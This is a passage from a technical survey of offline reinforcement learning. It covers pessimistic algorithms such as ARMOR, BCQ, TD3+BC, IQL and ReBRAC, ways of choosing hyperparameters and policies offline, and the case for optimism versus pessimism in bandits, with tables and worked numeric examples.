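where P ranges over the version space and J_P is the return in model P. An earlier paper, *ARMOR* (2022), describes the algorithm as a model-based extension of ATAC.

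If the version space contains the true model, this minimum is a lower bound on the true improvement, so by the same argument as for ATAC, the selected policy cannot be worse than the reference. Unlike ATAC's guarantee, this one holds even if the reference policy takes actions that never appear in the data. ARMOR can also compete with any policy the data cover, but that bound requires the data to cover the reference policy too.

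Maximizing the worst-case return differs from minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is the best possible return in a model minus the return obtained. Suppose the data are consistent with two models, X and Y, and there are two actions.

| Action | Return in X | Return in Y | Lowest return | Regret in X | Regret in Y | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
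| B | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A has the higher worst-case return, but B has the lower worst-case regret. A policy that takes A one time in seven lowers the worst-case regret further, to 6/7. An online learner could try both actions and find out which model is right, but an offline learner has to choose between the two criteria.

ARMOR leaves this choice to the reference policy. If the reference takes A, switching to B could lose 1, so ARMOR keeps A. If the reference takes B, switching to A could lose 6, so it keeps B. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that ARMOR cannot improve on a policy that is optimal in at least one model in the version space. Running ARMOR repeatedly on its own output therefore does not help.

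The code replaces the version space with weighted penalties for contradicting the data and for Bellman error in simulated runs. It trains one model network and two critics as an adversary to the policy. It uses states from simulated runs of both the learned policy and the reference policy instead of the reference policy's exact visit distribution. The guarantee can fail if the adversary is too weak.

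Bhardwaj and colleagues compared ARMOR on 14 datasets with a reference policy trained to imitate an expert. ARMOR was clearly better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the other nine, meaning that the confidence intervals overlapped. This test is lenient because noisier results make overlap more likely.

### Results on D4RL

The table uses scores from a 2022 comparison of several methods by Rigter and colleagues. It averages them over three robots for each type of walking and running data, and over six datasets for the ant robot's mazes. MOReL's walking and running scores match those in its 2020 paper, so they probably don't come from new runs.

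| Data | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | RAMBO | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 38.8 | 21.2 | 24.4 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 39.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 66.5 |
| Medium-replay | 58.9 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| Medium-expert | 25.2 | 85.9 | 99.1 | 81.8 | 102.3 |
| Ant mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 50.6 |

Models helped most on random and medium data. Model-based methods did badly in the mazes, possibly because their policies were too aggressive and ran into walls. ARMOR averaged 87.6 on the nine walking and running datasets without random data, about the same as ATAC's 88.0. It used one model network, while the other model-based methods used several.

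### How long to simulate, and how much to penalize

Errors accumulate along a simulated run. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 5 steps is correct about 95% of the time, but a run of 1,000 steps almost never is. To limit this, RAMBO simulates only 2 or 5 steps from each recorded state and uses its critic to estimate the return after that, whereas ARMOR simulates whole runs. RAMBO's results are sensitive to the number of steps simulated.

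Another option is to stop each simulated run when it reaches a region where the model is unreliable. The algorithm in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, and the paper shows that it is equivalent to planning in a model like MOReL's, with a final state that gives zero reward instead of a large negative one. Zero is a cautious value if rewards are never negative, but if every step gives a reward of −1, stopping early looks attractive.

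*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these designs as parts that researchers can combine, including MOReL's early stopping, MOPO's reward penalty and COMBO's policy update.

The best penalty also depends on whether the task will change after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies offline with different balances between predicted return and model uncertainty, then continued training them online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The paper's method keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them online, but a purely offline learner must choose one balance in advance.

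## Keeping the policy close to the data

Overestimating an action's value does harm only if the learner uses that action in a training target or in the final policy. An algorithm can therefore exclude unfamiliar actions instead of deciding how far to lower their values. Excluding an action has the same effect as setting its value to minus infinity, so this is also a form of pessimism, although it can leave the value estimates of the remaining actions unchanged.

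### BCQ and BEAR: choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues, whose Hopper experiments showed how offline training fails, proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. They train a generative model to imitate the recorded actions in each state. To compute a target at s′, BCQ then does the following:

1. Draw several candidate actions from the generative model.
2. Let another network shift each candidate by a small, limited amount to raise its Q-value.
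3. Value each candidate at λ times the lower of two critics' estimates plus 1 − λ times the higher, and use the best result.

BCQ copies the data when it has one candidate and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when it has very many candidates and unlimited shifts. Step 3 adds some pessimism about unfamiliar states, where the critics tend to disagree. For example, with λ = 0.75, estimates of 6 and 10 are combined into 7.

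The main theorem applies to finite tabular problems with deterministic environments. If the data consist of whole runs, maximizing over only the recorded actions yields the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. This policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from any recorded state. The proof needs determinism because one sample is then enough to learn everything about an action. In the bandit with 101 arms, every arm appears in the data, so the restriction excludes nothing and the learner still picks a poor arm.

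In experiments on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy on every task, and it used the same settings throughout. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this noisy expert.

Kumar and colleagues argue that BCQ stays too close to the behavior policy. If the data come from random actions, a policy that stays close to the behavior policy must also act almost at random. Their algorithm, BEAR, aims to restrict which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. If 90% of the recorded actions in a state are A and 10% are B, a policy that always takes B is acceptable.

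BEAR approximates this rule by limiting the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples. With only four or five samples, this distance depends mostly on the range of actions and little on their frequencies. BEAR clearly beat BCQ on data from half-trained policies, where BCQ often did no better than copying the data. BEAR did worse on such data when Kumar and colleagues replaced the distance with a KL divergence, which compares the actions' probabilities.

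Their bound on the loss has one term for how far the allowed policies can move from the data and another for how much the restriction reduces performance. Allowing more actions raises the first and lowers the second. The first term also depends on f, the share of the data that comes from the least-represented state the allowed actions can reach. With γ = 0.99, f = 0.001 and a minimum action probability of 0.1, the coverage coefficient in the bound can be about 89,000 times that of the behavior policy.

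### Restricting states as well as actions

Suppose a state appears once in 100,000 transitions. The action recorded there is 100% of the data for that state, so a rule based on action probabilities accepts it, even though its value is estimated from a single sample. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows that BCQ and BEAR can fail for this reason. In a small problem designed for the paper, tabular versions of these methods did worse as the dataset grew, because rare states began to appear in it. The methods recovered only once the dataset contained enough samples of those states.

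Liu and colleagues' algorithms estimate the share μ(s, a) of each state-action pair in the data. If the estimate is below a threshold b, they count the pair's value as zero in every target. Zero is the lowest possible value here because returns are never negative.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that rarely leaves the accepted pairs. If that policy spends a share ε of its discounted time outside them, the main terms of the bound on the loss are of order

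C V √( log(|F||Π|/δ)/n ) / (1 − γ)³ + V ε/(1 − γ).

Here C is at most 1/b for discrete problems, and V, F, Π and δ have the same meaning as in Bellman-consistent pessimism. The theorem assumes completeness for the modified Bellman operator but doesn't require the data to cover every policy. Raising b reduces C but excludes more policies from the comparison.

The bound also has a term for errors in the estimate of μ, and this term can be very large. With C = 100 and γ = 0.9, a total variation error of 0.001 adds 600 times the largest possible return to the bound. The version-space method avoids this term because it never estimates μ.

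In a test on Hopper, Liu and colleagues added a filter to BCQ that excludes the least familiar 2% of states. Ordinary BCQ improved on the behavior policy at first and then got worse, while the filtered version kept its gains.

### Small changes at every step can add up

Jiang and Xie raise a more general objection to methods that keep the policy close to the data one action at a time. If the policy takes no action more than K times as often as the behavior policy does, a run of H steps can still be K^H times as likely under the policy as under the behavior policy. With K = 1.1 and 100 steps, this is about 14,000. Guarantees based on value functions depend instead on how well the data cover the states and actions that the policy visits.

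Suppose the behavior policy goes left or right with equal probability, and we want to evaluate a policy that always goes right. The action ratio is 2 at every step. In an environment with a single state, the coverage coefficient is also 2, however long the run. Now suppose each step to the right leads to the next room in a corridor, and any step to the left ends the run. About one run in a million contains 20 steps to the right, so a dataset of 100,000 runs has about a 9% chance of including at least one. If every step counts equally, the coverage coefficient for a 20-step run is about 105,000.

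A logarithmic penalty such as the KL divergence is weaker still. In the corridor it adds only 0.69 per step, or about 14 over the whole run, while the ratio reaches a million. Jiang and Xie point out that KL limits in language-model training have the same weakness.

There are several replies to this objection:

- The product stays small if the policy changes very little. With K = 1 + 1/H, it never exceeds about 2.7. But for a 100-step task, this only allows a probability of 0.5 to rise to 0.505.
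- A policy can also make large changes in a few places. Doubling an action's probability at three steps and copying the data elsewhere gives a product of 8.
- The product is a worst case. Different action sequences often lead to the same states, as in the one-state example.
- A method can restrict states directly, as Liu and colleagues do. Kumar and colleagues also suggest this as future work, since restricting actions can be too cautious on data from a mixture of policies.

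None of these replies guarantees that a limit on actions alone is enough. The case for the simplest methods therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### TD3+BC: one imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they could change in an online algorithm to make it work offline. They started from TD3, which trains a policy with one fixed action per state and uses the lower of two critics in its targets. Their version, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximizes

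average over the data of λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with λ = 2.5 / (average of |Q(s, a)|).

The squared term is a standard imitation loss called behavioral cloning (hence "BC"). The normalization is necessary because Q depends on the scale of the rewards, while the squared term does not. Multiplying all rewards by 10 reduces λ by a factor of 10, so the balance between the two terms stays the same. The only other change is to rescale each state feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

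Suppose the average |Q| is 500, so λ is 0.005. If Q rises by 100 per unit of action around a recorded action, the best action is 0.25 away from the recorded one. If an extrapolation error makes the slope 1,000, the shift becomes 2.5, which exceeds the full width of the action range from −1 to 1. The imitation term therefore discourages unfamiliar actions but cannot rule them out. Like CQL's penalty, it doesn't shrink as the data grow, and Fujimoto and Gu offer no guarantee for it.

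TD3+BC did as well as far more complicated methods. Its scores on 15 locomotion datasets added up to 979, compared with 975 for Fisher-BRC, which also trains a generative model, 764 for CQL, and 595 for behavioral cloning, which only imitates the data. The official CQL code scored lower in this comparison than in CQL's own paper. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC and more than four hours for CQL. Without the imitation term, TD3+BC did poorly on everything except some of the data collected by a random policy.

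Fujimoto and Gu also found that all the offline methods they tested, including their own, produced unreliable policies. The worst of ten test runs often scored far below the average, which happened much less often with policies trained online.

### IQL: learning values without unseen actions

TD3+BC still asks its critic about the policy's own actions, which may be missing from the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), trains its critic on recorded actions only. It uses a second function V(s) to estimate how good the better recorded actions in a state are. V minimizes the average of

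w (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.

The result is the τ-expectile of the recorded actions' values. With τ = 0.5 it is their average, and a higher τ moves it toward the highest value. For example, if the data for a state contain a good action worth 10 and a bad one worth 0, raising τ moves the result toward 10.

| τ | V if half of the actions are good | V if a tenth are good |
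|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.2 |

IQL then trains Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′), which requires no action at s′. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains, V approaches the maximum of Q as τ approaches 1, and increasing β moves the policy from copying the recorded actions toward choosing greedily.

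*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as a typical τ and describes the resulting values as conservative. They are lower than the maximum Q-learning would use, but higher than the average over the recorded actions. IQL is pessimistic in that unseen actions cannot raise V and rare ones raise it only a little. This does not make V a lower bound on a policy's true value, and the limit as τ approaches 1 does not protect against sampling error.

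The final imitation step provides some protection. In the bandit with 101 arms, suppose Q equals each arm's average in the data and 30 poor arms have a perfect average. The weighted policy picks one of these 30 arms only about 1% of the time with β = 3, because the good arm has 10,000 samples, but about 90% of the time with β = 20.

### ReBRAC: penalties on both the actor and the critic

*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach* added several improvements to TD3+BC and named the result ReBRAC. The actor keeps its imitation penalty, with weight β₁. The critic's target becomes

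r + γ( Q(s′, a′) − β₂(a′ − â′)² ),

where a′ is the policy's action in s′ and â′ is the recorded one. The target is therefore lower for an action that leads to states where the policy departs from the data, much as PEVI's penalties carry back to earlier steps. If the squared difference is 0.1 at every later step, β₂ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the penalties lower the estimate by 9.9.

ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, larger batches on some tasks, a γ of 0.999 in the ant-robot mazes, and layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside the critic on a steady scale. In the table below, the TD3+BC and IQL scores come from the retuned versions, and the CQL scores come from earlier papers.

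| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Ant mazes (6) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Robot hand (12) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

On the walking and running data, ReBRAC came close to EDAC's average of 85.2 without a large ensemble. The researchers then removed one part at a time, which gave these averages over all three groups:

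| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| Without the critic penalty | 71.5 |
| Without layer normalization | 38.0 |
| Without the actor penalty | 11.4 |
| Retuned TD3+BC | 58.3 |

The critic penalty, the part closest to the theory of pessimism, made almost no difference. Keeping the actor close to the data was essential, and so was layer normalization. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites a parallel study in which layer normalization helped prevent extreme extrapolation by the critic, so it may partly serve the same purpose as an explicit penalty. In the mazes, using the usual discount factor of γ = 0.99 lowered the score from 75.3 to 21.0.

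### Better values or better use of them

In 2024, Seohong Park and colleagues tested whether offline methods are limited by their value estimates or by how they turn those estimates into a policy. They combined different methods of learning values with different methods of extracting a policy, and found that the choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value-learning method. Weighted imitation, the usual choice for IQL, made poor use of the values, and a TD3+BC-style objective usually did better with the same critic.

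Weighted imitation only changes how often the policy copies each recorded action, but TD3+BC can move beyond those actions. For example, if the recorded actions are 0.2 and 0.4 and Q keeps rising up to 0.5, TD3+BC can choose 0.5. This helps only if the critic is accurate slightly beyond the data. Park and colleagues found that policies often failed because they encountered unfamiliar states when deployed, which limiting their actions does not prevent.

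A squared imitation term can also pull the policy toward actions that never appear in the data. If half of the recorded actions in a state are −0.8 and half are 0.8, the term pulls a policy with one fixed action toward 0. Flow Q-learning (Park et al., 2025) addresses this with a flow model, a generative model that turns random noise into actions over several small steps and can represent both choices. A separate policy network learns to produce a similar action from the same noise in one step while also raising the Q-value. Training can then improve the policy without computing gradients through all the flow model's steps. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* continues this line of work on one-step flow policies.

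Long tasks remain difficult even with far more data. In another 2025 study, Park and colleagues trained several offline methods on up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times as many as in a typical benchmark dataset. On complex tasks, the standard methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. Results improved substantially when they shortened the effective horizon, using either targets that span several recorded steps or policies that set intermediate goals. They attribute much of the difficulty to errors that build up over many rounds of bootstrapping.

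## Setting the strength of the penalty without testing online

In the bandit with 101 arms, the number of arms, the sample sizes and a chosen failure probability determined the penalty exactly. Deep methods instead have a coefficient, such as ATAC's β or CQL's α, for which the theory rarely gives a usable value. Researchers therefore usually train policies with several values and test them all in the simulator, but a purely offline learner cannot run such tests.

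The penalty weight from theory can be far too large in practice, as it is for the ensemble method PBRL. Ignoring constants and logarithms, PBRL's theorem sets the weight to the number of steps times the square root of the number of features, which is about 16,000 for 1,000 steps and 256 features. The largest weight that worked well in the experiments was 0.01, which is 1.6 million times smaller. This comparison is rough, because disagreement between deep networks may be on a different scale from the theorem's confidence width. Still, the theoretical weight would be unusable. If rewards are at most 1, the return over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000, but a disagreement of 0.1 between the critics would produce a penalty of 1,600.

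### Why held-out data do not settle the choice

In supervised learning, developers choose settings by testing each trained model on held-out data. With 10,000 held-out examples, a classifier's measured error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of its true rate with 95% probability, regardless of how the developers trained it. The closest equivalent that Jiang and Xie describe for reinforcement learning is importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the behavior policy. The resulting estimate of the new policy's return is correct on average, but its noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

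Importance sampling is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. A common alternative is fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which holds the policy fixed and repeatedly fits a Q-function to its Bellman targets. FQE avoids importance sampling's exponential noise, but it requires choosing a network, learning rate and training time. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation, since tuning the training method first requires tuning the evaluator. Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, derives four ways to choose FQE's settings. A newer evaluator, from *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), still has a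 parameter to tune. Its best value varies between environments, and the paper treats choosing it offline as a separate problem.

Comparing Bellman errors on held-out data doesn't solve the problem either. As in the example with states S, X and Y, the simple estimate of the error can be lower for a wrong value function than for the right one, even with unlimited data. Correcting the estimate requires another regression, which has its own settings to choose.

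A simpler rule is to pick the policy whose own critic predicts the highest return. This is particularly risky for choosing the strength of a penalty. Weaker penalties usually produce higher estimates, so the rule tends to select the weakest one.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such rules on simulated control tasks that included a robot arm and a humanoid. For each task they trained 256 policies with different network sizes, learning rates, training times and algorithms. They ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true value, and used these results only to check the selection rules. The three algorithms trained their critics in the same way but their policies differently:

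- behavioral cloning copies the recorded actions;
- CRR also copies them, but prefers those with high estimated values;
- D4PG maximizes the critic's value without staying close to the data.

The critics overestimated returns on every task, most of all for D4PG and least for behavioral cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest critic estimates but the lowest actual returns. Re-evaluating the policies with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation, and the predicted value of the initial states was the most useful statistic for ranking them. Paine and colleagues concluded that offline selection is achievable, but they left open how to choose FQE's own settings. They also found that policies close to the behavior policy were easier to rank.

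Some applied work still relies on the critic to select a policy. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies delaying buses to keep their spacing even, chooses among trained policies by their average critic value in the last training epoch.

### BVFT: averaging over pairs that look the same to both candidates

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found a way to compare value functions without training another one. Their method, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), scores a candidate f against each other candidate g as follows:

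1. Round the values of f and g to a chosen resolution.
2. Group the recorded state-action pairs so that, within each group, f has the same rounded value everywhere and so does g.
3. In each group, average f's Bellman targets.
4. Compute the root mean square difference between f and these averages.

The candidate's final score is its worst result against any opponent, and BVFT selects the candidate with the lowest score.

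Suppose there are 1,000 starting states instead of the single state S, and each appears once in the data. Half of them lead to X, which ends the run with a reward of 0, and half to Y, which ends it with a reward of 10. As before, there is one action and no discounting. Both candidates value every starting state at 5, so BVFT puts all 1,000 in the same group.

| Group | Share of data | Correct function | Its average target | Wrong function | Its average target |
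|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Y | 1/4 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

The correct function scores 0 and the wrong one about 1.8. Averaging the targets over a group removes noise, which averaging them for each state separately would not have done, because no starting state appears twice. The number of groups depends on the candidates' values, not on the number of states.

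BVFT has to round values because real networks almost never give two states exactly the same value. If the values of the starting states varied slightly around 5 and BVFT did not round them, each state would form its own group. The score would then equal the simple estimate, and BVFT would select the wrong function. But if the rounding is too coarse, the groups mix pairs with different true values, and even the correct function gets a poor score.

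Xie and Jiang's theorem sets the resolution to (1 − γ)²εV/(16√C), where V is the largest possible return, εV is the permitted loss and C measures coverage. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the resolution is about one sixteen-millionth of V. This allows up to 256 trillion groups, and the theorem requires about 10²⁴ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Zhang and Jiang replaced this formula with a search over a grid of resolutions. They keep the resolution with the lowest score, because noise raises the score when the resolution is too fine and rounding error raises it when the resolution is too coarse. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed resolution chosen in hindsight.

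In tests on five Atari games and four small control problems, BVFT chose among 10 or 15 policies using 50,000 transitions. It almost always did much better than the simple Bellman error. Picking the candidate with the highest average Q-value worked well on some tasks, such as Pong, but failed badly on others, such as Seaquest. The results were similar when CQL had trained the candidates, so a pessimistic training method did not make this rule safe. On Atari, FQE needed about 20 times as much data as BVFT to choose equally well.

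On simulated robots, however, neither BVFT nor any other method without settings to tune consistently beat a random ranking. BVFT needs at least one candidate close to the true value function, and the candidate critics were too inaccurate. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran FQE on each policy with several settings and used a version of BVFT to choose among the results. This did about as well as, or better than, the best single FQE setting, but FQE used a million transitions.

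BVFT also requires every action to have a minimum share of the data in every state, and no next state to be much more likely after any action than it is in the data. This condition is stronger than the all-policy coverage that pessimism makes unnecessary, so the theorem doesn't apply to the datasets where the strength of the penalty matters most. Zhang and Jiang suggest a pessimistic version, but the groups change from one comparison to the next, so a state-action pair can count as covered in one comparison and not in another.

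### Successors to BVFT

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced LSTD-Tournament, a selector that removes the rounding. It multiplies a candidate's one-step error, Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π), by another candidate's value for (s, a) and averages the product over the data. The score is the largest absolute average across all the multiplying candidates. As in the density-ratio methods, the error is not squared, so the noise averages out. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one 6.25.

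Halving LSTD-Tournament's error bound takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times for BVFT. But LSTD-Tournament's bound becomes very loose when two candidates are nearly the same, as candidates from neighboring penalty settings often are.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply the one-step error by the difference between two candidates instead. If one of the candidates is correct, this difference is exactly the other's error. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), also subtracts a term that grows with the square of the difference, so that a very bad opponent cannot dominate a good candidate's score. Its guarantee tolerates nearly identical candidates and doesn't require any of them to be exactly right. It does assume that the Bellman equation does not hide differences between candidates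 under the data distribution, which can fail when the policy and the data differ. A second version avoids this assumption by reweighting the data to match the policy's visits, but then it has to estimate the weights.

They compared the selectors on an existing Hopper benchmark and on 220 combinations of datasets and policies from DeepOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation. The table shows the average error in the policy's estimated value. Hopper errors are in units of return, and DeepOPE errors are fractions of the difference between the best and worst policies' values.

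| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV without reweighting | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

PBV did best on Hopper, but its error roughly tripled when coverage was poor. On DeepOPE, the new selectors performed about equally well, and their average error was almost 60% of the range of policy values. Some of that error may come from the 60 FQE candidates rather than the selector, and errors shared by several policies would not change their ranking. Still, estimates this inaccurate are unlikely to distinguish two penalty settings whose returns differ by a few percent.

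### Counting how many policies were tested

If offline selection is unreliable, a fair comparison should at least count the online tests behind each score. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, define the online evaluation budget as the number of trained policies that someone can try in the real environment. For a budget of B, they calculate the expected return of the best policy among B picked at random from all those trained. The table shows some of their Hopper results, which use published data from an earlier benchmark. BREMEN is a model-based method.

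| Method | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 | All settings (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 (3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 (30) |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 (12) |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 (12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 (12) |

With a single test, CQL and behavioral cloning are about equal. CQL beats behavioral cloning by 30% in the last column, the only one a conventional results table would show. That column favors CQL because the earlier benchmark had tried ten times as many settings for it as for behavioral cloning. CRR leads BREMEN with up to four tests and trails it with eight.

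Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then compared CQL, TD3+BC and behavioral cloning on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control, trying the same number of settings for each method. Behavioral cloning was again competitive when the budget was small. They also tested several offline selection rules, including FQE. No rule was best on every task, and picking policies at random was sometimes as good as any rule. Choosing the policies whose actions were closest to the recorded ones often worked reasonably well.

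### Counting episodes as well

These calculations assume that testing a policy reveals its true average return, but a single episode can be misleading. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts episodes instead of policies. It also treats the range of allowed settings as part of the method and keeps that range the same for every dataset.

They trained 20 policies for each method and dataset, with settings drawn at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then simulated tuning 500 times. In each simulation, they took eight of the 20 policies and used a bandit algorithm to choose which one to run for the next episode. After each episode, they recorded the true average return of the policy that looked best so far.

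This takes many training runs, so speed matters. CORL, a widely used library, takes 180 minutes to train one CQL policy on the researchers' hardware, or 60 hours for 20 policies. The researchers' own code takes about 10 minutes per policy, or just over three hours for all 20.

No method did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was the best method for at least one number of episodes on five of them, and IQL on four. Outside the walking and running tasks, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked higher than sixth out of ten and never beat behavioral cloning. Their original papers tested them only on simulated robot control, mostly walking and running, so their settings may suit only those tasks.

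More testing sometimes made the choice worse. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum return. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while five others each score 100 in 40% of episodes and 30 in the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five looks better than the steady policy. Jackson and colleagues call policies like these five distractor policies, and found that they did more harm when the tuning procedure had more policies to choose from.

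### Comparing one penalty with another

Claims that one penalty beats another usually compare each method's best score after tuning. An offline user may have no way to find the settings that produced those scores. The ranges that Jackson and colleagues took from earlier work show how much the choice of setting can vary.

| Method | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | weight on the Q-value | 1 to 4 |
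| ReBRAC | imitation penalty on the actor | 0.0005 to 1 |
| ReBRAC | imitation penalty on the critic | 0 to 0.1 |
| SAC-N | number of critics | 5 to 200 |
| EDAC | weight on diversity | 0 to 1,000 |

ReBRAC's actor penalty varies by a factor of 2,000, so its tuned score is a poor guide to the performance a user would get by guessing the penalty. Even these ranges depend on online testing, because researchers found many of them by tuning on the same benchmark.

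Comparing complete algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's learned model with ReBRAC's way of training the policy, and the result beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. Reported scores for the same algorithm also vary widely. CQL's score on Hopper's medium data is 86.6 in the ATAC paper's table, 61.9 in An and colleagues' and 7.6 in Jackson and colleagues' reimplementation. These papers differ in dataset versions, code and settings, any of which could change a ranking more than the choice of penalty does.

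There is stronger evidence that some form of pessimism helps than that any particular penalty is best. For example, removing ReBRAC's actor penalty lowered its score by far more than the difference between most competing methods. A small lead on D4RL is weak evidence for a method unless its competitors had the same tuning budget and the lead persists when that budget is small.

*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited budget of online interactions between testing candidate policies and training them further, and reports better results than committing to one policy or dividing the budget equally. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) tests settings in a model built from recorded transitions, for agents that will then learn online. Unlike a policy that stays fixed after offline training, these agents can recover from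 a poor initial choice.

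## Where weaker pessimism, or none, does as well

Pessimism makes a learner pass over good actions that the data barely cover. How much this hurts performance depends on the data, and in some settings less cautious rules do just as well.

### Optimism is as good in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study bandit rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

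average in the data + α/√n,

where n is the number of samples of that arm. A negative α gives the lower-bound rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that favors rarely tried arms. For fixed sample sizes, they prove that every α from a full lower confidence bound to a full upper one is minimax optimal, up to logarithms. The worst-case loss shrinks as one over the square root of the smallest sample size, and no rule can improve on that rate.

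In the bandit with 101 arms, swapping the means turns the greedy rule's failure into a success.

| Mean of the well-sampled arm | Mean of the other 100 | Loss, lower-bound rule | Loss, greedy or optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The earlier minimax optimality results for pessimism apply only to problems where the data cover the best policy to a given degree, which excludes the second row. Xiao and colleagues allow the arms to have any mean rewards, so the worst case for the lower-bound rule is one where the best arm has hardly any data.

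The second row may be rarer in practice, because the optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every arm that is worse than some good arm, while the lower-bound rule needs plenty of data on just one good arm. Suppose there are ten arms and a random five of them have unlimited data. The lower-bound rule then has the better guarantee unless those five are the five worst arms, which has probability 1 in 252. In simulations, the lower-bound rule was the best of the three on a growing share of problems as the number of arms increased. With two arms, it and the optimistic rule were each best on half of the problems.

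A stricter standard would require a rule to come close to the best possible performance on every individual problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can do this from a fixed dataset. Suppose two arms have 100 samples each, the noise has variance 1, and the means differ by 0.5. The greedy rule picks the wrong arm about once in 5,000 datasets. A rule that picks arm 1 unless arm 2's average is at least 0.2 higher errs once in 2.7 million datasets if arm 1 is better, but once in 59 if arm 2 is better. No single rule can match this one when arm 1 is better and also match its counterpart favoring arm 2 when arm 2 is better. But the losses are all small, so a huge ratio between them need not matter much to a user.

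Their case for pessimism uses a different measure, which divides a rule's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. In the first row of the table, the best arm's 10,000 samples determine its value to within about 0.005, so the greedy rule's loss of 0.3 is 60 times the difficulty. In the second row, each of the best arms has a single sample with a typical error of about 0.5, so the lower-bound rule's loss is smaller than the difficulty. They prove that the ratio for the lower-bound rule never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset size. For the greedy and optimistic rules, it can grow without limit.

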